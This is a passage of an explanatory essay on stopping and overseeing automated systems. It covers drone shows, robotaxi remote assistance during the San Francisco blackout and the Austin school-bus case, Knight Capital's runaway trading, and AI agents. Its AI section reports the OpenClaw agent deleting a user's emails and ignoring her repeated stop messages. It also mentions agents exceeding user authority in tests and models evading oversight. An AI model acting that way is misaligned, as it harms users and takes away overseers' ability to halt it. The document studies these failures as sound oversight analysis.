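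The waiver also sets thresholds for stopping. If five or more drones behave abnormally, the pilot must hold the show and land. The pilot must land the drones immediately if three hit the hard fence, if one catches fire, or if a collision does not lead to a normal automatic response. The Orlando collisions would almost certainly have met the last condition. The NTSB's preliminary report does not mention whether the 2024 waiver had similar thresholds.

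Fixed thresholds spare the pilot a difficult decision during an emergency, much as a factory worker should not have to weigh the consequences before pressing a stop button. But they help only if the operator has already planned how to land from any point in the show. If the pilot has to land immediately but has only a slow, multi-step pause command, the thresholds leave them no better off than the pilot in Orlando.

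A threshold of five is also much stricter for a large fleet. Suppose each drone independently has a 1 in 5,000 chance of behaving abnormally during a show. A show with 500 drones would almost never reach the threshold, but about one in three shows with 18,825 drones would reach it and be stopped. Stopping that often may be justified for safety, but it also gives operators a reason to argue about what counts as abnormal.

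Congress has ordered the FAA to write broader rules, known as Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. The FAA published a proposal in August 2025 and had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. Ryan (2026) reported the next day, in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that the agency had missed the deadline. The rule had been under White House review since July. Show crews keep their drones in sight, so they will probably still need waivers under Part 107 after Part 108 takes effect.

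## Robotaxi fleets and their remote staff

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, carry passengers day and night in several cities at once. Nobody watches each car continuously, unlike in a drone show, where the pilot can watch the whole fleet for the few minutes it is in the air. When the driving software has low confidence about what to do, the car contacts a person for remote assistance, which is advice or permission given from a distance while the car continues to drive itself. Aurora (2026), a US company with driverless trucks, compares remote assistance to the help dispatchers give human truck drivers.

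Alphabet's Waymo is the leading US robotaxi company. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. This ratio works only if few cars need help at the same time.

### How a Waymo car gets advice

Suppose a Waymo car finds its lane blocked by an unusual road closure. It sends a request, and software assigns the request to a free agent with the right training. The agent looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path. The car then checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect and either follows or rejects it, while the agent becomes available to other cars.

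In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff. Waymo wrote in its letter to him that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". The car may stop or keep moving while it waits, and it resolves most of its questions before an agent answers. In one case Waymo described, an agent suggested a route that a cyclist was about to cross, and the car waited for the cyclist to pass before taking it.

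Remote agents give or withhold consent when a stopped car requests permission to proceed, and they redirect a car when they suggest a new path. Waymo's agents cannot take over, but a senior US team that deals with collisions and the police has one tool that comes close. The team can prompt a car that has stopped in the lane beside the hard shoulder of a fast road to creep off the road at 2 mph (3 km/h). As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

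Because agents do not monitor the cars, they avoid the long, uneventful watches that Bainbridge warned about. But when a request arrives, the agent has not been following that car and has only a few seconds to work out where it is, what is around it and why it needs help, so the display has to show all of this at once. Waymo rates its agents on speed as well as accuracy, which may discourage them from double-checking their answers.

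### Tesla's remote driving

Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, lets its remote operators drive a car only as a last resort. They first try advice and simple commands, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, operators can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph (16 km/h). Remote driving lets Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

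Electrek (2026) reports three crashes with a remote operator at the controls. In July 2025, a Tesla would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. The remote operator accelerated, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. The third crash was in Houston.

The speed limit made these crashes less severe but did not prevent them. Both operators whose speeds are known were driving below it. Tesla has not published how often its staff drive remotely, so three crashes are too few to show how risky the practice is. They do suggest that moving a stuck car remotely is harder than the low speed implies. The operator takes over in an awkward spot that the software has already failed to handle, and has to judge distances from a screen.

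### How much delay advice can tolerate

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, compared the latency between each company's vehicles and its staff.

| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it |
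| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figures given |

Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and point out that no federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. They particularly criticize Waymo, the only one of the seven companies with agents overseas.

The companies reply that delays in remote advice are tolerable because the vehicle keeps driving itself. Zoox, a robotaxi company, wrote to Markey that its cars would not act on guidance that no longer matched the scene around them. Aurora's trucks are supposed to remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway.

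The companies have the better argument on latency. Using an agent in the Philippines adds 0.2 s to the round trip, which makes little difference when the agent takes several seconds to answer and the car is often standing still. Delay is more serious for Tesla, whose remote staff can drive the cars. At 10 mph, with a delay of 300 ms in each direction, a car travels 2.7 m after an obstacle appears before the driver's response can take effect, even if the driver reacts instantly. Tesla therefore had more reason than most companies to publish its delays.

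But the companies' argument also depends on cars being able to wait safely for an answer and rejecting wrong ones. Hundreds of cars in San Francisco blocked traffic while they waited, and a car in Austin accepted a wrong answer.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars.

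The cars handled the blackout well at first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But as the blackout continued into the evening, many cars sent confirmation requests at about the same time. Remote staff fell behind in answering them, and cars stood at junctions waiting for replies.

The Voice of San Francisco covered a city hearing on the events in March 2026. Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and there were 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each, so some cars stopped more than once.

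The city's emergency staff noticed the problem almost immediately but could not reach anyone who could move the cars. They called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted a Waymo executive directly.

According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo's cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its responses to hotline calls.

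Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups. It said it had wanted passengers to finish their trips, and that the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars had trouble. He called the event an "operational management failure" and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

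Koopman's criticism is persuasive because Waymo had a fleet-wide override. It could order all the cars to park without an agent examining each junction. An earlier order would have inconvenienced passengers, but it would have given the cars a better chance of reaching the kerb before the streets jammed.

### Why an average staffing ratio misleads

A fleet with enough staff on most days can still be overwhelmed. If, for example, each request takes 30 s of an agent's time, 70 agents can clear 140 requests a minute.

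If each of the 3,000 cars requests help once an hour on an ordinary day, the fleet produces 50 requests a minute and keeps about 25 agents busy. If the requests are independent, the number per minute typically varies by about seven (the square root of 50) and would practically never reach 140.

If a blackout causes 1,000 of those cars to each request help every five minutes, they send 200 requests a minute, and the backlog grows by 60 a minute even if the rest of the fleet needs no help. After five minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one will take more than two minutes to reach an agent.

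The backlog would grow more slowly and level off with about 300 cars waiting or getting help, because a car waiting for an answer does not drive on to the next dark signal and send another request. The other 700 cars, each sending a request every five minutes, would produce the 140 requests a minute that the agents can handle.

| Situation | Requests each car makes | Agent's time per request | Cars waiting or getting help |
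|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 3,000 cars | One an hour | 30 s | About 25 |
| Blackout, 1,000 cars | One every 5 minutes of driving | 30 s | About 300 |
| Blackout, confusing scenes | One every 5 minutes of driving | 60 s | About 650 |

In the last row, requests take twice as long to answer, and the number of cars held up more than doubles. Answers could easily slow down that much as the streets fill with stationary cars, because an agent then has to find a way around them as well as check the junction.

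The fleet has one agent for every 43 cars in all three rows. That ratio is useful for planning when cars need help for unrelated reasons, because a quiet hour for one car offsets a busy hour for another. In a blackout, the cars all need help for the same reason, so their requests arrive together. A storm, a street festival or a faulty software update could have the same effect.

To keep up with 200 requests a minute, the company in the example would need 100 agents, or it could halve the requests, which 70 agents could then handle. Waymo chose to reduce requests by sending its cars information about power cuts, so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check at some junctions where a car would have asked for help. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and takes robotaxis out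 of service if necessary, which limits requests without making each car less cautious.

A shortage of agents may not fully explain what happened in San Francisco. If cars crossed 7,000 dark signals between noon and 11 p.m., that is about 11 crossings a minute. Six agents could have answered a question about every crossing if each answer took 30 s. The requests must have been concentrated in a short period, taken much longer than 30 s or come from cars that needed help repeatedly for a much larger staff to fall behind. The company may also have assigned requests to agents badly.

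Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, suspected the last of these in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, based on what he had seen elsewhere in the industry. He argues that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In such a jam, the order in which staff answer requests matters, because a car at the back cannot use its permission to go until the one in front has moved. Waymo later told the city that it was creating a system to prioritise problems.

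None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its vehicles receive help. Waymo treats the figure as a trade secret and considers the raw number of requests a poor measure of how well its cars drive. The second point is reasonable, since a car programmed to be cautious may request help it doesn't need. But outsiders cannot judge whether 70 agents are enough without knowing how many requests arrive in the busiest minutes.

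Better cars could make the next blackout harder to handle. Waymo says its cars request help less often per mile than they used to, and that it will adjust its staffing accordingly. If it employs only enough agents for an average day, it will need fewer agents per car as requests decline, and will then have fewer available on a day when every car has the same problem.

### The school bus in Austin

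US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, even when approaching from the opposite direction. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car passed a bus that was loading students in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026.

A car with nobody on board was approaching a bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent this question to an agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

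The car had handled the difficult part correctly by detecting a possible problem, stopping where it could wait safely and sending a relevant question to remote staff. The human response then led the car to act illegally.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether the link was slow. A missing licence is an unlikely explanation, because the agents without US licences work in the Philippines and this one was in Michigan. A slow link is also unlikely, because the car had been stationary and the school bus stop arms were still out when it moved, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene.

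The case is stronger evidence for another of the office's criticisms, that companies trust too much in the car's ability to reject bad advice. A car can reject a path when its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, because it then has its own evidence that the path is unsafe. In Austin, the car requested help because it was unsure about the bus, so it presumably had little evidence to contradict the agent. The ability to reject advice therefore gives the least protection when the car most needs a person's help.

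The wording of the question may have made a mistake easier, because "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. Two separate questions would have shown which the agent meant. The NTSB's preliminary account, from March 2026, does not explain the agent's answer or give a probable cause.

A wrong "yes" would have kept an empty car waiting a little longer, but a wrong "no" could have killed a child. One remedy would be to require a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each agent were wrong once in 100 times, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. But two people looking at the same unclear picture might well make the same mistake, and the second check would lengthen the queue on a busy day.

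A month before this incident, Waymo had recalled the software in 3,067 cars because of a different fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes how some cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on because their software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo had updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, but an update of this kind could not prevent an agent from giving a wrong answer in January.

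Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars on 9 November 2026 to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the school bus incidents occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. Austin's schools had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's had recorded six. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school bus citation since March. That may reflect better driving, but a car can also pass a school bus illegally without being cited.

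### Are remote assistants drivers?

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo said that its agents guide the cars but do not drive them. Koopman disputes this in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving, even if the car steers itself. Waymo had called the agent's information "just one additional input", but Koopman replies that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just one input to a computer.

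In its letter to Markey later that month, Waymo insisted that the car does all the driving. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed in 2025 that the programme followed an industry standard that distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving.

Both descriptions are partly right about Austin. The agent could not steer or accelerate, so an audit of the controls would not have found a remote driver. But one word from the agent determined whether the car waited or drove past a bus full of children. A rule based only on who operates the controls will not cover this kind of influence.

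The answer affects which qualifications the agents need and who is accountable for their mistakes. Smith also questions how the cars should be classified. A Level 4 vehicle is supposed to reach a safe state without help. If a car waiting for advice pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, Smith thinks it may belong in Level 3, in which a driver on board takes over on request.

Koopman considers the combined safety of the car and its assistants more important than the label. Waymo reports that its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles than human drivers in the same areas. Since the cars had remote help during those miles, this is evidence about the safety of the cars and assistants together. However, a crash rate does not count an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late, and it provides little evidence about rare days when the remote help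 breaks down.

### Who can override when the car does not ask

Remote assistance depends on the car detecting that it has a problem. The school bus fault behind the recall was dangerous because the cars detected no problem and drove on. No agent was watching them, so nobody at Waymo could object at the time.

Several people could still intervene when a car has not asked for help, but each has to find out about the problem another way.

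| Person | What they can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Speak to remote staff | The car may be empty |
| Police officer or firefighter | Call the company, speak through the car or use a manual override | Has to get through to staff or reach the car |
| Remote agent | Stop the car, if the system allows it | Has to learn which car is in trouble |
| City emergency official | Order vehicles out of an area | Cannot correct a mistake elsewhere |
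| Company manager | Restrict or suspend the whole fleet | May decide too late |

Remote staff cannot be relied on to prevent a collision that is seconds away. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet (6 m). To prevent the dragging, a remote agent would have had to be watching already, understand that she was under the car and keep the car from moving again. Waymo makes the car, not its remote staff, responsible for avoiding collisions.

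People outside the car are more useful against mistakes that last for minutes or happen repeatedly. In a 2026 recall notice, NHTSA describes Waymo software that could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. A car that failed to recognise the closure would not have sent remote staff a query about it. Waymo restricted its cars' freeway driving while it worked on a fix. This override was slow, but it protected people without anyone having to spot an individual car in the wrong place.

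### California's 2026 rules

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. They implement a 2024 state law and were not prompted by the blackout, but several address what went wrong that day. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains the requirements for remote staff, and the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the emergency requirements.

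- **Calls from first responders:** Since 1 July 2026, companies must answer an emergency line within 30 s. The person answering must know the situation of the vehicle in question. First responders beside the vehicle must be able to reach such a person just as quickly through a voice link.
- **Closed zones:** City emergency officials can close an area electronically. Companies then have two minutes to direct their vehicles out of it, and no others may enter.
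- **Stopping a vehicle:** Remote assistants must be able to immobilise a vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop. Emergency crews must have access to manual override systems.
- **Restrictions on the fleet:** The state can limit a company's fleet size, area or hours of operation. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

The power to immobilise a vehicle is the most important change for overrides. A car may sensibly reject a suggested path, but neither a car nor a robot in a swarm should be able to reject a stop command. The remote assistant still has to know that a stop is needed, and the 30-second rule helps by connecting them to someone who can see the car.

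The time limits do not ensure that a blocked road is cleared quickly. Under the 30-second limit, Waymo would have had to answer the caller who waited 53 minutes far sooner, but it would not have had to clear the road by then. The two-minute limit applies only to giving the order to leave, so a car could receive the order in time and still be stuck behind other stationary cars half an hour later. The 30-second limit also covers only calls from first responders, not the cars' requests to remote staff, which caused the backlog in San Francisco.

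Companies must now report when a vehicle becomes immobilised in a traffic lane, including how long it stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's vehicles stopped at once. This should help regulators detect failures that don't show up in averages. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it away. A car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then drove on would apparently not count, which would leave out many of the 1,593 stoppages during the blackout.

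The rules also require remote assistants to have a driving licence, but the state accepts foreign ones, so Waymo can keep its agents in the Philippines. Markey wants stricter national standards. In March 2026, he asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and announced a bill that would cover agents' location and qualifications, latency and reporting.

Federal regulators have focused on how the vehicles themselves behave. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation warned developers about driverless vehicles that had entered emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was developing safety requirements to address these problems.

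The same month, regulators cleared the way for some robotaxis to operate without steering wheels, and possibly later without brake pedals, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). A firefighter can get into a stalled car that has a steering wheel and drive it out of the way. A car without one needs some other manual override for moving it, which has to work when the remote staff are busy or the phone network is down.

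## Stopping software at Knight Capital and in AI agents

Software can be hard to stop in time because it can do so much before anyone reacts. Stopping it should otherwise be easier than stopping a drone, which can fall on a crowd, or a robotaxi, which can block an ambulance. In 2012, trading software at the US broker Knight Capital made about 4 million unwanted trades in 45 minutes while staff tried to work out what was wrong. AI agents, which use a computer to carry out tasks by themselves, act more slowly, but they can still delete hundreds of emails before their user gets to the keyboard.

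### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems was a router called SMARS, which split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. The fullest account of the router's failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

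In late July 2012, Knight updated SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The update reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

The update should have replaced Power Peg, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the reused setting would switch on Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should.

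The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began sending a group of staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the opening. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight had far more time to act than any Patriot crew or driver, and the repair would have been simple.

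Once the market opened, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already completed. It and later the other servers turned 212 parent orders into about 4 million trades, roughly 19,000 per parent order. Senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But their monitoring tool did not display the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large positions came from.

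Knight's technicians looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Going back to the previous version is a common response to a bad update, but here the previous version contained Power Peg, so those seven servers began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. Halting the router did not put the firm in a safe state, because it could still lose money from price changes until it closed the positions.

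Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system. SMARS carried about one per cent of US share trading, so disconnecting it by mistake would have upset customers and lost some business, but leaving it connected cost an average of $10 million a minute. Knight would have benefited from ISO's rule that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing an emergency stop.

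### Limits that act before people can

The SEC already had a rule to prevent such failures. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, are clearly wrong in price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under this rule.

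Knight's monitoring tool measured positions only after the trades that created them, and it could not stop the next order. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in positions over 2,700 seconds, an average of $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit would have triggered in less than a second. Even at an eighth of that rate, while only one server was faulty, it would have triggered in less than seven seconds.

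EU law requires firms that use trading algorithms to have both automatic limits and a manual stop. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, they must check orders against limits on price, value and volume before sending them, and must limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. When an algorithm reaches that limit, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on, much as an emergency stop button stays latched until someone releases it.

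The manual stop, called "kill functionality", must let a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, information that Knight's staff lacked when they looked at the account. The US rule does not mention a kill switch, but a broker could hardly manage the risks the rule covers without some way to disconnect.

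The EU regulation gives a firm's monitoring system up to five seconds to raise an alert. Knight averaged about 7,400 trades in that time. If a person then took three seconds to press a kill switch, the firm would have about $20 million in unwanted positions, which is ten times the account's limit but 0.3 per cent of what Knight accumulated. A human override at that speed would have prevented most of the loss, but only an automatic limit could have kept the account within its limit.

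An automatic limit low enough to catch every fault may also halt legitimate trading on an unusually busy day, when a broker's customers most need to trade. Checks that compare a program's output with its instructions are less likely to do this. The SEC pointed out that Knight had no control that compared orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Thousands of trades for one customer order would have looked wrong even on a busy day.

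### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, gave an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw access to her email. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced her account of what happened on his blog. The agent ran on a Mac mini desktop computer, and she messaged it from her phone. She had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete but to take no action until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger.

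An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task reaches that limit, the agent's software shortens the earlier text, a process called compaction. Yue believed compaction had removed her instruction to wait. However, Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had also tried to delete every instruction to "be proactive" and might have missed one, so the cause is uncertain.

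Her screenshot shows that her messages failed to stop the agent. At 6:00 p.m. she asked it what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, it stopped only after Yue ran to the computer and killed all the processes on it.

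Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) puts the number of deleted emails at over 200, and the OECD's AI incident database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts it in the "hundreds". All three accounts are based on Yue's own posts. The screenshot is good evidence that the agent carried on after she told it to stop, but it is less clear how many emails were deleted.

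SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. This reply does not establish that the rule was still in the model's working text during the deletions, because her question itself mentioned the rule. The same article describes an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded their users' authority in 19.2 per cent of test runs. Test runs may not resemble everyday use, but the result suggests that Yue's experience was not an isolated case.

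### Why a typed "stop" is weak

A typed message can stop an agent only if the software passes it to the model and the model then interprets it as more important than its task and acts on it. The software may not pass the message on until the current command has finished. Even if the model does stop, a script it started earlier may keep running. The red button on a robot arm avoids these problems because it breaks the circuit whatever the robot's software is doing.

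A control outside the agent does not need the model's cooperation. Models have sometimes evaded oversight in researchers' tests, which is another reason not to depend on that cooperation.

| Override | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Typed message | The agent, if the model reads it and complies | The current command, scripts, subagents |
| Halting the process | The agent on that computer | Separate processes and jobs on other computers |
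| Revoking credentials | New access to one account from anywhere | Work that does not need that account |
| Blocking at the email service or bank | Actions that have not yet gone through | Everything the agent does elsewhere |

Credentials are the passwords or digital keys that let an agent use an account. Revoking them would also have worked from Yue's phone, although finding the right settings page might have taken her longer than running to the computer. Some services keep accepting a key for a while after the user revokes it, and a user in a hurry may not remember which accounts the agent can use. A single "revoke everything" control would be quicker.

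Agents can also hand parts of a task to subagents, which may run on different computers. Stopping the main agent does not necessarily stop its subagents, so its software must record everything the agent has started, and a stop command must reach all of it. Factories have the same problem when a worker cannot tell which robots a stop button controls.

A phone message could still be a good way to stop an agent if a simple program handled the word "stop" before the model saw it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, records whether users can halt each one. According to the index, users can pause or stop Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at any time. This is more useful to someone at the computer than to someone who has gone out and left the agent working.

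Limiting the agent's speed would reduce the damage from a late stop, as it would have at Knight. If the email service had let the agent delete no more than ten emails a minute without new approval, the agent could have deleted only about 30 in the three minutes between Yue's first and last messages.

### Pausing and undoing

Pausing an agent prevents further actions but does not undo those it has already taken. The EU's kill functionality has the same limit, because it cancels only orders that have not yet led to a trade. Knight's completed trades were binding, so the firm could get out of them only by making more trades at whatever price the market offered.

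Many computer tasks are easier to reverse. Email programs usually keep deleted messages for a time, and version control stores earlier copies of programmers' files. Yue's agent's messages referred to moving emails to the "trash", so she could probably have recovered them if the agent used the ordinary trash folder. An email to a customer is harder to take back, but some programs hold a message for a few seconds after the user clicks "send" so that the user can cancel it.

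A pause can also leave a job half done. If an agent is renaming 1,000 files and stops after 600, other programs may be unable to find the renamed files or the remaining 400. The user then needs a list of what the agent has changed and a choice between finishing the job and reversing it. Anthropic's researchers estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones.

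Undoing a change can make a fault worse, as happened when Knight's technicians removed the new code to reverse the update. Stopping everything first is safer, because a person who is no longer under time pressure can check what the earlier state contained before deciding what to reverse.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise agents in ordinary work. Claude Code normally asks for approval before each action, but users can switch on automatic approval and interrupt the agent if they see a problem. The researchers divided sessions into "turns", which start when the agent begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

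| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic infers that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when needed. In supervisory control terms, they give up consent and rely on stops and redirects. Anthropic therefore argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action, and suggests focusing on whether people can intervene effectively.

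The figures are consistent with this interpretation but do not prove it. Users who have switched off approvals can no longer refuse an action in advance, so they have to interrupt instead. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The Decoder, a German technology news site, interpreted the same figures less favourably and reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

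Most of the interruptions were not emergencies either. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study did not measure how often users stopped a harmful action in time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. If Bainbridge was right that people can watch closely for only about half an hour, few will do so for 45 minutes.

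Anthropic also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *SWE-chat* (2026), an outside study of real programming sessions, found instead that Claude Code asked for clarification in only 3.0 to 3.2 per cent of turns, while users interrupted 3.5 to 5.2 per cent. Users also objected to the agent's response after about 46 per cent of prompts, so they were not passive, but they mostly objected after the work was done.

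Anthropic studied only its own models and used one of them, Claude, to classify the data. Claude tended to overestimate human involvement, so the estimate that a person was involved in some way in 73 per cent of actions is probably too high. Programming is also unusually easy to supervise because people can test software before they release it, which they can't do with payments sent by an agent.

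### How much an approval is worth

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93 per cent of permission requests and, over time, stop paying close attention to them. A high approval rate would be harmless if nearly all the requests were safe and users caught the rest, but later figures suggest that users do not catch the unsafe ones.

*Approval is not oversight* (2026), a commentary by the software company Unless, relays results that Anthropic published alongside a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Human review caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89 per cent. Anthropic had a reason to welcome this comparison because it was announcing that the automated check would become the default, although Unless considers it the last company with a reason to make human review look bad. Paid testers may also have been less careful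 than people protecting their own files.

Even so, the gap is large. The automated check missed 11 per cent of dangerous commands. If people caught 13.6 per cent of those, the two together would still miss about 9.5 per cent, so a human click after the automated check would add little.

Part of the problem is that the person deciding may see only a command such as "run the deployment tool", which can look harmless and still overwrite a file. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested an approval system that runs a command in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no lasting harm, and reports what changed. In one case, the user had asked for a database update that also deleted three tables of data. After the report showed the deletions, the agent made a backup and ran only the part the user wanted.

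The approver in that study was an AI model that typically decided in 3.2 seconds, but the same reports could also help people. A typical report was 0.9 KB, or roughly 150 words, while the full record was 62.5 KB, or about 10,000 words. Someone with thirty requests to answer might read the reports but certainly not the full records.

Better information still does not guarantee independent judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an agent that favoured one of several options at random. The analysts chose the option it favoured 86 per cent of the time. Often more than one answer was reasonable, so this was not necessarily automation bias of the kind Hawley found in Patriot crews. But it does mean that an expert's approval reveals little about what the expert would have chosen alone.

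### Supervising many agents

One person can now run several agents at once, so the limits on fan-out apply again. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, summarises a study of Anthropic's staff. By August 2026, the agents they directed were working six hours for every hour the staff worked. In interactive sessions, the agent spent about 80 per cent of the time waiting for a person's answer.

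A programming agent can usually wait safely for an answer, unlike a drone with a ten-minute battery, but waiting requests put pressure on the person to clear the queue. According to Fortin, one engineer compared the job to minding small children, who make as much fuss about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. An interface should therefore rank requests by how much harm a wrong answer could do and whether anyone could reverse it, rather than by order of arrival.

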